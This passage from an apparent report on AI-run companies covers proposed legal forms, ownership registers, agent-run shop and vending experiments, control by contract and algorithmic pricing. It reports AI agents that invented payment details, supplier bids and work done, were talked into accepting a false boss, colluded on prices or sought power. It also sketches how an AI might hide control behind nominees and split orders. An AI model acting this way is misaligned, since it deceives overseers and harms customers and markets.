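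Fasken sets out a further criticism, that the threat of damages is only part of what restrains a company. Human managers can lose their jobs, reputations or liberty, and they have consciences. An AI manager has none of these to lose, and the member is protected as long as it supplies enough capital and stays out of wrongdoing. This is the hardest objection to answer, because more capital would compensate victims but give no one inside the company a reason to refuse a harmful plan.

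On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer with concerns that the plan could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors" from responsibility for reckless acts, and that hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. Meyer said the letter had come five days before an election and promised to wait for "the political winds" to die down. Democrats then won the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Comer will lose the chair in January and his inquiry may lapse.

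At the end of October the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Nobody had introduced it as a bill by 19 November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Legislators return in January 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### Argentina's automated companies

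On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to overhaul the country's 1972 companies law. The bill recognises the "automated company", which must include the word "Automated" in its name, according to a summary by the law firm Marval, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. It also creates a legal form for DAOs, the organisations run by automated contracts that appear in Critch's story.

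Accounts of the bill differ on whether an automated company needs any humans. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* reports that the bill allows companies with no employees or human managers, while some legal commentary on its DAO provisions assumes there are human administrators behind the software. Article 14, as quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, covers a company of any type that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs neither employees nor "human resources" for its "ordinary operation". This wording removes the need for a human workforce but does not settle who may sit on the board, because appointing directors is arguably not part of a company's ordinary operation.

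An automated company would still need at least one owner when it starts, because Article 1 of the Argentine government's preliminary draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines a company as one or more persons who commit themselves to contribute to it. That owner could be another company. Marval points out that the bill lets single-member companies hold stakes in other single-member companies, so an investigator might have to trace ownership through several of them to reach a human.

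Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the version of the bill sent to the Senate as allowing boards made up of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. If they are right, no human would have to manage the company, as press accounts say, though someone would still have to found it. This would be a large change because, as El Cronista explains, existing Argentine law has no concept of a company without persons, whether individuals or legal entities represented by humans.

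Under the bill, an automated company would pay out of its own assets for any damage its AI caused. An official gave elDiarioAR the example of an algorithm that writes news articles, which a newspaper could hire as a company. The company would be liable for what the algorithm wrote. The bill also forbids public registries to issue resolutions that restrict the law, so a registry might be unable, on its own authority, to require every automated company to have a human contact.

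Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports objections about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that the senators would seek changes to require responsible humans in automated companies. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also provides for automated companies with human responsibility and identification of their real owners. The Senate was still debating the government's bill in October, so the final law may well require a responsible human, which the original text did not.

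### Who is the beneficial owner?

Knobel, of the campaign group Tax Justice Network, distinguishes four situations in which the rule that only a human can be a beneficial owner could cause trouble. In two of them a human remains in control. In one, someone uses AI to invent an identity and forge the documents needed to register a company. This is similar to using a nominee, except that the police have no real person to question. In the other, someone has AI choose a company's name and country and file the papers, perhaps for hundreds of companies at once. Knobel thinks regulators should treat this like the trade in shelf companies, which sellers set up in advance for later buyers.

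In the third situation, a person or a company registers the new firm but leaves an AI system in sole control. In the fourth, the AI also registers the firm. For example, somebody might ask an open-source AI to make money, and the AI might decide to set up companies in which that person owns nothing. Registries could try to use online tests to exclude AI applicants, but Knobel expects that AI may learn to pass them.

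He argues that a founder who only pays for an AI service and has no influence over its decisions could not reasonably count as the beneficial owner on the basis of control. That seems right for Bayern's engineer, who has resigned and cannot return. It is less convincing for the member of a Delaware AIC, who can change the AI or close the company at any time. Most people would say someone with that power has ultimate control, even if they never use it.

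Knobel would define a beneficial owner to include any human who gains from the AI-controlled company, especially financially, and he notes that Colombia already counts the right to receive dividends. Registries would have to collect information on assets, bank accounts and payments as well as passports. At the motor factory, investigators using this test would find the firm that designed the motors and collects most of the earnings, which they could not find by searching the share register. Knobel also suggests holding beneficial owners liable for harm the company causes. This liability might make the design firm's owners answerable for a plant they do not direct.

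Knobel bases the test on the expectation that people will continue using AI for their own gain. If an AI system keeps the profits and spends them on more machines, no human receives a dividend. The test could still identify the member of an AIC, who has a right to the profits even if none are paid out, but a company without members has nobody with such a right. Suppliers and employees benefit in a sense, but a register listing them all as owners would be useless.

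False identities would make the register fail in a different way. The AI could open an account in an invented person's name and pay dividends into it, and the register would then show a human beneficiary. To discover the deception, investigators would have to follow the money out of the account, and they might find that it returned to the factory as a loan.

### Identifying the AI itself

The article *How to Count AIs* (2026) covers how to establish which AI system did something and distinguishes two kinds of identity. A "thin" identity links an AI's actions to a human who can answer for them. A "thick" identity identifies the AI as a lasting unit with stable goals, which is difficult because software can be copied, split up or merged. The article proposes the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run.

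The owners would supply the thin identity, while the thick identity is meant to develop from incentives. An AI that controls a company's money has a reason to keep it away from systems with other goals, so over time each A-corp should come to contain only AIs with the same goals. Courts could then deal with the company without determining how many AIs are inside it.

If an A-corp's AI keeps the profits, the owner's name is still on record and the money is available to pay claims. But an owner who never receives anything has little reason to supervise the firm. If the owner is a nominee or made up, the thin identity doesn't identify a real owner. One AI could also run several A-corps behind different nominees, and the register would show them as unrelated companies.

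Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a more technical approach in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running copy of an AI system could carry an identifier that others can check, linked to information such as who deployed it. Businesses could then refuse to deal with AI agents without one. Because the identifier is attached to the software, it would work whether or not any human took the profits. It would still fail if whoever deployed the system gave a false name.

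It would also fail if nobody knew there was an AI to identify. Delaware's disclosure rule has the same limitation, since it applies only to companies registered as AICs. If the plant manager at an ordinary LLC privately followed an AI's instructions and signed every email himself, the factory's customers would have no reason to ask for an identifier.

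## Businesses that AI agents have run so far

The evidence about AI-run firms comes mainly from owners who openly put an AI agent in charge as an experiment, because a plant manager who privately followed an AI's instructions would leave few traces. The owners' businesses were small: an office snack fridge, a gift shop, a café and a start-up with one app.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Its partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat service Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius was told in its instructions that it owned the business. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an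 hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes below cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It announced an end to discount codes but resumed them within days.

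For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the company still gave Claudius no way to pay for anything, so that it would always check with a human before buying.

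Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than appointing Cash.

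During a vote on what to call the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one name. Claudius ended up announcing that a human colleague, Mihir, was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Anyone who can persuade an agent to accept a new boss can in practice direct the firm without buying shares in it.

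Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system in their newsroom. Futurism reported that that agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Simulated vending machines

Simulations cost less than real shops, and researchers can repeat them. In Andon Labs' original test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model managed one simulated vending machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and sent emails protesting against the continued fees.

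Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in February 2026, Futurism reports. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that by August, Claude Opus 5 had set a record average of $11,182 in a year of competitive operation, but had invented supplier bids. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year.

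Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than its predecessors. It still took part in price-fixing, but less than they did, and Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in them. An owner who chose an agent by profit alone might therefore pick a less honest one.

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a larger business. Each model ran 20 simulated vending machines from one warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The researchers based customer demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines. New stock took three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan, so the agent had to plan ahead.

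The models competed against a conventional program that uses a standard inventory formula. The formula weighs the profit lost on a missed sale against the cost of an unsold item. If a missed sale costs 3 yuan and an unsold packet costs 1 yuan, the program stocks enough to meet demand 3/(3+1), or 75 per cent, of the time.

The program finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three of its runs, while the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. Every run made money. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines empty on a quarter of all machine-days, and in one run Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had no recent sales and 2,158 units already in the warehouse. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the start, so there was little sign that the agents learned from experience.

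These results come from a single simulated world with three runs per model, and the researchers could not use real data to check how the simulated customers respond to prices. The results still show that, in simulation, the best current model can run a small distribution network better than a good conventional program. They also show that a firm could automate much of its purchasing without a modern AI agent.

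### A gift shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Unlike Claudius, Luna could spend money directly. It hired decorators, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

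Andon Market's website called the shop "AI-owned" and listed the AI agent Luna as "Owner". Legally, the staff work for Andon Labs, whose human team decides personnel matters. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, claims that most daily decisions need no human but that Luna asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), Andon Labs has stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

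Luna was a lenient manager. It let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning and approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* relays an interview in which one employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written.

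After five months the shop had made about $20,000 in sales and had just over $60,000 left, etailment reports. Sales were therefore roughly $130 a day, while Luna had calculated that the shop needed $500 a day to break even. Entrepreneur instead reports a loss of $62,000, but it may have mistaken the remaining balance for the loss.

The true loss is probably larger than the fall in the balance. About $60,000 left the account over the five months, including the money from sales. Rent for that period would be $37,500, and the AI cost Andon Labs about $20,000. Together these would leave almost nothing for stock and wages, so Andon Labs presumably paid some of the bills separately. Andon Labs may not mind the loss. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for the company.

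The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* notes that the website names a Swedish company, Vectorview AB, as the café's operator.

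By November, the Stockholm café run by the AI Mona was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and running Mona often cost as much as the day's revenue or more (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). An early PYMNTS report, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, was much too optimistic.

### A start-up and a company registration

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI to find out whether AI agents could staff a company. He was co-chief executive with an agent called Kyle, and other agents ran technology, marketing and personnel. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that the agents built a working app prototype within three months, but only in a highly structured setting, and that they had earned nothing by May 2026.

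Ratliff estimated that HurumoAI's agents made up about a tenth of what they told him. One reported a 40 per cent improvement in the app's mobile performance when nobody had worked on it. The agents rarely kept working without prompting, but after he joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it, until he shut them down. HurumoAI is a weak example of an AI-run firm because Ratliff supplied most of the direction himself.

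The company that sells the service claims that an AI agent called Manfred formed a company, Aineko LLC, in Ohio in May 2026. The seller benefits if people believe this. A state filing could confirm that Aineko exists, but not who decided to create it. Ohio also requires a new LLC to name a registered agent to receive legal papers. Software can fill in all the forms, but to get a federal tax number, which banks normally ask for, the company must name a human as its "responsible party". Without independent evidence that Manfred acted on its own initiative, Aineko is best treated as a company that someone used software to register.

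The table compares the trials, leaving out Aineko.

| Trial | Legal owner | Bank account | What the agent decided alone | Who could stop it | Result | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Joint project of Anthropic and Andon Labs | Unclear | Stock, prices, discounts | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Loss | Sales below cost, invented payment details |
| Project Vend, phase two | As above | Unclear; a human checked purchases | Prices, customer orders | As above | Mostly profitable weeks | Gullibility, a false chief executive |
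| Vending-Bench 2 | None (simulation) | Simulated | Purchases, prices, suppliers | Researchers | About $8,000 from $500 (Opus 4.6) | Far below the estimate for a good human strategy |
| AutoVend | None (simulation) | Simulated | Purchases, prices, restocking | Researchers | 92,000 to 309,000 yuan from 40,000 | Empty machines, surplus stock |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Funded by Andon Labs; Luna had a card | Purchases, prices, shifts | Andon Labs | Balance down almost $40,000 in five months | Weak sales, forgotten rules |
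| Andon Café | Vectorview AB, as operator | Unclear | Menu, suppliers, restocking | Andon Labs | AI costs often above revenue | Few customers, useless orders |
| HurumoAI | Founded by Ratliff; shareholding unclear | Unclear | Some day-to-day tasks | Ratliff | No revenue by May 2026 | Invented work, little initiative |

### From shops to industrial plants

An AI system makes a decision when its output goes straight to a supplier, a worker or a machine. If a person must accept its proposal first, the system is only advising. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius only advised on purchases, because a human checked them. Luna, by contrast, decides what its shop buys.

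Software already makes some decisions of this kind in heavy industry. In the organised electricity markets of the United States, grid operators use programs that calculate about every five minutes how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading power lines. These programs solve a fixed mathematical problem, and control-room staff supervise them.

In 2016, a system that Google built with its AI laboratory DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018, Google let a later version apply the settings itself, within safety limits and with operators able to take over. That version controlled physical equipment directly, but it could not choose a data centre's customers, sign its contracts or spend its revenue.

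An AI system in charge of an industrial firm would need authority over both the machines and the business. None of the trials here combined the two, so they are not evidence that AI-run firms control significant industrial capacity today. They don't rule it out either, because a firm with something to hide would conceal its agents or understate their role, whereas Andon Labs publicises its agents and even overstated Luna's legal role.

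Some of these results are also too old to show what current models can do. The original Vending-Bench breakdowns and the first phase of Project Vend involved models from 2024 and early 2025, and Project Vend's second phase and HurumoAI also predate the current generation. AutoVend is a better measure of current ability, though only in simulation. The shops are recent, but their losses come from rent, location and a lack of customers as well as the agents' mistakes.

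An AI agent can stay in charge of a business without making a profit. Andon Labs plans to keep Luna's shop open for the full three years of the lease to learn from the experiment. A state or a wealthy owner could keep an AI system in charge of a loss-making factory for reasons other than profit.

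## Control by contract: power plants in California and Chinese internet companies

Andon Labs leased a building for the shop run by its agent Luna instead of buying one. Companies also use much larger assets without owning them. Airlines fly rented aircraft, and electronics brands sell millions of phones made in other companies' factories. Each contract lets the customer make some decisions about an asset and leaves the rest to its owner.

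| Contract | The contract holder decides | The owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tolling agreement for a power plant | When the plant runs, what fuel it gets and who buys the power | Staffing, maintenance and whether a unit is fit to run |
| Contract manufacturing | The product's design, the quantity and often the parts suppliers | Staffing, machinery and which other orders to accept |
| Exclusive supply | Who receives the output and, under some contracts, how much the plant makes | How to make it |
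| Loan with conditions | Whether the borrower may take on more debt, sell major assets or pay dividends | Everything else, until the borrower breaks a condition |
| Lease of a factory or machine | What to make with it, when and for whom | Whether to sell it and who gets it after the lease |
| Time charter of a ship | Where the ship goes and what it carries | The crew, safety and repairs |
| Bareboat charter of a ship | Nearly everything, including the crew and repairs | Whether to sell the ship |

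A lender's rights are mostly vetoes, but they grow when the borrower gets into trouble. For example, if a manufacturer breaks a promise to keep its debts below three times its annual earnings, the lender may be able to demand immediate repayment. The lender might then agree to wait only if the manufacturer replaces its factory manager or closes a production line.

In contract manufacturing, the factory's owner may not know what the product is for. The Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts to order for A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network claimed it did not know what they were for. American rules for screening foreign investment recognise that a contract can give someone control of a business, but most company registers do not.

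### How Williams directed AES's plants

In 1998, subsidiaries of the American power company AES signed a tolling agreement with Williams, an Oklahoma energy company, for their gas-fired plants in Southern California. Williams supplied the natural gas, and AES turned it into electricity for a fee.

Williams could order any unit to run as long as AES declared it available, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC accuses Williams and AES of withholding power* (2001). Williams also sold the power. AES paid for operation and maintenance, and the two companies were supposed to coordinate the timing of outages. AES said it ran the plants at a fixed price and received no market revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Firms Ordered to Justify Taking Plants Offline*.

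California's grid operator, CAISO, had designated some of these units "reliability must-run" because it needed them to keep the local network stable. It could call on them at prices tied to a contract or to their running costs. In April and May 2000 CAISO tried to call on two of them, Alamitos 4 in Long Beach and Huntington Beach 2, but they were unavailable, so it had to use other AES units. Williams also sold the power from those units, at bids near $750 per megawatt-hour, although they cost only about $63 per megawatt-hour to run. Williams therefore earned more when its must-run units were out of service.

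On 14 March 2001 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in the United States, accused the two companies of withholding the must-run units to run more profitable ones. FERC ordered them to explain why they should not refund $10.8 million.

FERC's investigators relied on recordings of phone calls, which energy traders routinely keep. A court order made their sealed findings public in November 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *New Evidence of Fraud in Power Crisis* describes a call on 27 April 2000 in which a Williams employee told AES that "Williams wanted the outage to run long" at the Long Beach plant, which had closed for repairs two days before. Later that day she told a senior AES employee that she didn't want to do anything underhanded, and he assured her he understood. AES extended the outage to 5 May.

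At Huntington Beach, AES suggested shutting down a unit because running it would use up pollution credits. When CAISO objected, Williams blamed mussel shells in the cooling tunnels. CAISO rejected that too, and Williams then reported an unspecified "forced outage". The outages at the two plants totalled 17 days, and investigators calculated that Williams earned more than $10 million from them.

The Los Angeles Times' *Power Marketer Ordered by FERC to Refund $8 Million* (2001) reported that Williams agreed to refund $8 million under an order FERC issued on 30 April 2001. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. Both said the outages were legitimate spring maintenance, though Williams conceded that its employees had an inappropriate conversation.

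The recordings are good evidence that Williams influenced how long the Long Beach unit stayed shut, even though the contract let Williams run only units that AES had declared available. The contract had been on public file at FERC since July 1999, because FERC had refused to waive its rule requiring power marketers to file long-term agreements. Anyone who read it could have known nine months before the outages that Williams chose when the available units ran. Investigators needed the recorded phone calls to learn that Williams had also asked AES to keep a unit shut.

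### The same plants under JPMorgan

In 2007 Williams transferred the tolling agreement to a company called BE CA. JPMorgan Chase acquired BE CA in 2008 when it took over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. FERC's *Order on Reliability Must-Run Agreement* (2013) traces these transfers. AES owned the plants covered by the agreement throughout, so a check of their ownership would have shown no change.

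JPMorgan paid AES $170 million a year for rights to about 4,000 megawatts of generating capacity, but had sublet all of it until the end of 2010. To gain experience before then, JPMorgan's traders acquired short-term rights to two other generators, Huntington Beach 3 and 4, and used them to test a bidding strategy that FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) explains.

If CAISO selected a plant in its auction for the next day's electricity, it guaranteed the plant at least the price it had quoted for running at minimum output. For one generator, JPMorgan quoted about $90 per megawatt-hour for minimum output, twice the running cost, while market prices averaged $30 to $35. CAISO would normally have rejected such an expensive plant, so JPMorgan offered the rest of the generator's output at minus $30, meaning it would pay CAISO to take the electricity. This lowered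 the average price enough for CAISO's software to select the plant. The next day, JPMorgan bid slightly above the market price for this additional output, so CAISO often told the plant to run only at its minimum.

On 22 September 2010, one of the generators earned $71,962 at market prices but cost $106,567 to run. CAISO paid a further $159,987, which turned that loss into a profit of $125,382.

JPMorgan agreed in July 2013 to pay $410 million over 12 bidding strategies in California and the Midwest. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that it had broken the rules. Within about six months of the start of the first strategy, CAISO had asked FERC for a rule change to block it. CAISO could act that quickly because it received all the bids and knew who had submitted them.

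JPMorgan had also inherited a veto from a second agreement, signed the same day in 1998, which gave AES and Williams each a say over new generating capacity the other might add nearby. In 2012, with the San Onofre nuclear station out of service, CAISO wanted AES to convert Huntington Beach 3 and 4 into machines that would steady the grid's voltage. CAISO warned that without the conversion, certain line failures could force it to cut up to 800 megawatts of demand, about a sixth of San Diego's peak. The tolling agreement did not cover these two generators, but JPMorgan refused to consent or to accept that its consent was unnecessary.

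FERC's *Order on Petition for Declaratory Order* (2013) rejected JPMorgan's claim that it could block the project, because the veto covered only capacity measured in megawatts, which the converted machines would not supply. During the dispute, CAISO pointed out that JPMorgan had never reported the two generators to FERC as assets under its control. JPMorgan replied that the second agreement gave it no control that it had to report, even though it was claiming a right to block the project.

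FERC requires power sellers to report changes in the "ownership or control" of generating plants. Its *Order Addressing Change in Status Filing and Providing Guidance* (2005) considers how this duty applies when one company manages energy for another's plant. Few industries have a regulator that asks about control by contract.

### How a Chinese company can have foreign investors but no foreign owners

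Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet and media businesses. Since the web portal Sina listed in New York in 2000, many Chinese internet companies have avoided these restrictions by giving foreign investors the profits through contracts instead of shares.

A hypothetical video site in Beijing has two founders, both Chinese citizens. They own all the shares in the operating company, which holds the licence. They also set up a company in the Cayman Islands, which sells shares to investors in New York. The Cayman company owns a Chinese subsidiary, but the subsidiary owns no part of the video site.

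The subsidiary lends the founders the money to fund the operating company. In return, they pledge their shares to the subsidiary as security and give it an option to have the shares transferred to itself or to a buyer of its choice. They also sign a power of attorney that lets it vote the shares. The operating company agrees to buy technical services only from the subsidiary. If the site makes 100 million yuan before paying for these services and the fee is 95 million, the foreign-owned group receives the fee and the operating company keeps 5 million.

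The operating company is a *variable interest entity* (VIE), a term from American accounting for certain companies that an investor can control without holding a majority of the votes. The investor's interest is called variable because its gains and losses depend on how the company does. The Cayman company adds the video site's revenue and profit to its own accounts as if it owned the site. It discloses the contracts in its prospectus, but the Chinese company register names only the founders as shareholders.

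The contracts can fail if the founders stop honouring them. The founders often also run the Cayman company and its subsidiary, so they would have to enforce the contracts against themselves.

Something similar happened at Alipay, the payment business of the internet company Alibaba. By 2010 Alibaba had moved Alipay's shares to a Chinese company controlled by its founder, Jack Ma, but kept control by contract. In early 2011 Alibaba's management ended the contracts, arguing that Alipay could not otherwise be sure of getting a licence from China's central bank. Yahoo, which owned about 43 per cent of Alibaba, said it found out only afterwards. Under a later settlement, Alibaba would receive between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay listed on a stock exchange or was sold.

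Chinese courts might also refuse to enforce the contracts, on the grounds that their purpose is to get around the ownership rules. The government can forbid such contracts in a particular industry. In July 2021 it banned foreign investors from controlling companies that tutored schoolchildren in academic subjects, including by contract. Investors in New York still held their Cayman shares, but the shares had lost most of their value.

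### The accounting test

IFRS 10, the accounting standard under which the motor factory had no controller, dates from 2011. *Consolidated Financial Statements (IFRS 10)* lists three conditions for control, which are power over the company, variable returns from it and a link between the two.

At the video site, the power of attorney gives the Cayman group power over the operating company, and the service fee gives it variable returns. The two are linked because the group can use its votes to choose managers who will increase the site's profit and keep paying the fee. The group therefore passes the test, provided it could enforce the contracts in practice. The investors in New York may still have no control, because the founders may hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else in the Cayman company. In that case, the founders direct the video site through both the Cayman company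 and the operating company.

The standard requires a company to reassess control when the facts change. Alibaba controlled Alipay through contracts until its management ended them. An auditor who applied the test correctly a month earlier would have found Alibaba in control.

The California case is harder, but AES probably controlled the company that owned the plants, while Williams controlled the use of the plants. Williams seems to meet all three conditions, since it decided when the plants ran, its profit depended on power prices, and it could use its decisions to raise that profit. But IFRS 10 applies these conditions to control of the company, which the fixed fee largely protected from power prices. The company's results depended more on maintenance costs and on how often the plants broke down, which were AES's responsibility.

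A later standard, IFRS 16, fits Williams better. It treats a contract as a lease if the customer directs the use of a specific asset and gets substantially all the economic benefits from that use. Neither standard existed in 2000, and American companies follow American accounting rules, so the comparison only illustrates how the tests work. Still, an official who wants to find the user of a plant should not rely on a test designed to find its parent company.

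### Four factories' worth of output with no factory

A firm can also direct a large amount of capacity without taking over any single plant. For example, if a firm that owns no plants books 10 per cent of the output of 40 factories, each able to make 20,000 motors a month, it gets 80,000 motors a month, as many as four of the factories can make.

The firm appears in no ownership records because it holds no shares. It buys at most a tenth of any factory's output, so each manager sees a useful but ordinary customer. It would not meet the IFRS 10 test for control at any of the 40 factories, because a supplier's dependence on a customer, even its main one, does not by itself give the customer power under the standard.

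Another accounting rule, IFRS 8, comes closer. Listed companies that follow it must disclose when a single customer provides 10 per cent or more of their revenue, but they don't have to name the customer. The firm could avoid even this disclosure by ordering 1,990 motors from each factory instead of 2,000.

Spreading the orders gives the firm less control over each factory, which could refuse the next order and keep nine-tenths of its business. But it also means that the firm would lose only 2,000 of its 80,000 motors if the authorities closed one of the factories. Human buyers would find it tedious to negotiate and monitor 40 contracts, but AI agents could presumably do much of this work cheaply.

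To find the firm, investigators would have to combine records that different people hold:

- **Orders** are in the factories' files and show quantities, delivery dates and designs. The same technical drawing at 40 factories would suggest a single buyer, even if the orders came from companies with different names.
- **Payments** are in bank records. If several buying companies pay the factories, investigators can check whether their money comes from the same source.
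- **Shipments** appear in freight bills and customs declarations, which may show that the motors all go to the same warehouse.

In countries with compulsory electronic invoicing, such as Italy and Brazil, the tax authority already receives invoices that name both buyer and seller. If the law allowed it, officials could add up one buyer's purchases from all its suppliers with a single search. This would be much harder if the 40 factories were in 20 countries.

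The firm could make the search harder by varying the designs, using several banks, and buying through ten companies that each ordered 200 motors a month from each factory. The motors would be harder to hide if the firm wanted to use them together, because it would have to bring them to the same place. If it meant to resell them, they might never be in one place.

Investigators would also find many innocent firms, since retailers and car makers routinely buy from dozens of suppliers, so they would have to ask why each buyer wanted the goods. They might miss an AI system that did the purchasing for 40 unconnected firms if each firm bought motors from one factory with its own money and had them delivered to its own warehouse.

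## Separate firms that act as one: pricing software and AI agents

An AI system that bought motors for 40 unconnected firms would probably give them similar buying habits without owning any part of them. An investigator who notices firms acting alike therefore has to work out why before concluding that anyone controls them.

### Four reasons why firms act alike

Suppose five motor factories with different owners raise their prices by 8 per cent in the same week. They may be responding to a rise in the price of copper. They may also be keeping prices high without any agreement, because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit coordination or tacit collusion. All five may use the same consultant or pricing software, or one person, group or AI system may secretly direct them.

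| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared market shock | Costs or demand changed first, and factories elsewhere reacted in the same way | Prices stay high after costs fall |
| Tacit coordination | When one factory cuts its price, the others respond with cuts that make the first one unprofitable | The factories ignore each other's price cuts |
| Shared adviser or software | Behaviour changes when the supplier updates the software, and a factory that cancels its subscription starts to behave differently | The factories acted alike before they bought it |
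| Hidden controller | One factory gives up profit to help another, or their money or orders come from the same source | The factories take profitable business from each other |

These causes can also occur together. For example, a hidden controller could send its orders to factories through ordinary pricing software, and the factories would then look like any other customers of the software supplier.

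### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Economists often study tacit coordination in a simulated market where two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. If each firm sets the best price for itself given what the other charges, both charge about $1.47 and earn about $22 per round, with profits scaled for convenience. A monopolist who owned both would charge about $1.92 and earn about $34 from each. When both firms charge $1.92, either can cut its price to $1.66 and earn about $41, while the other's profit drops to $20. But the threat of a response can keep prices high, because if the other firm responds and both prices fall to $1.47, each firm earns $12 less per round than before the cut.

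Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning programs to set prices in this market. A Q-learning program starts with no information about the market. It tries prices at random, keeps an estimate of the profit each price brings in each situation, and gradually settles on the best one. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge high prices. They typically captured 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist would make, which means $30 to $33 per round in the example. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

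The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and few real firms could sustain so much trial and error. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to competitors.

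Adopting pricing software raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with just two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted, which could be because the programs slowly learned not to undercut each other. The researchers could not see whose software the stations had bought, so they could not rule out a shared supplier.

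### Language models that set prices

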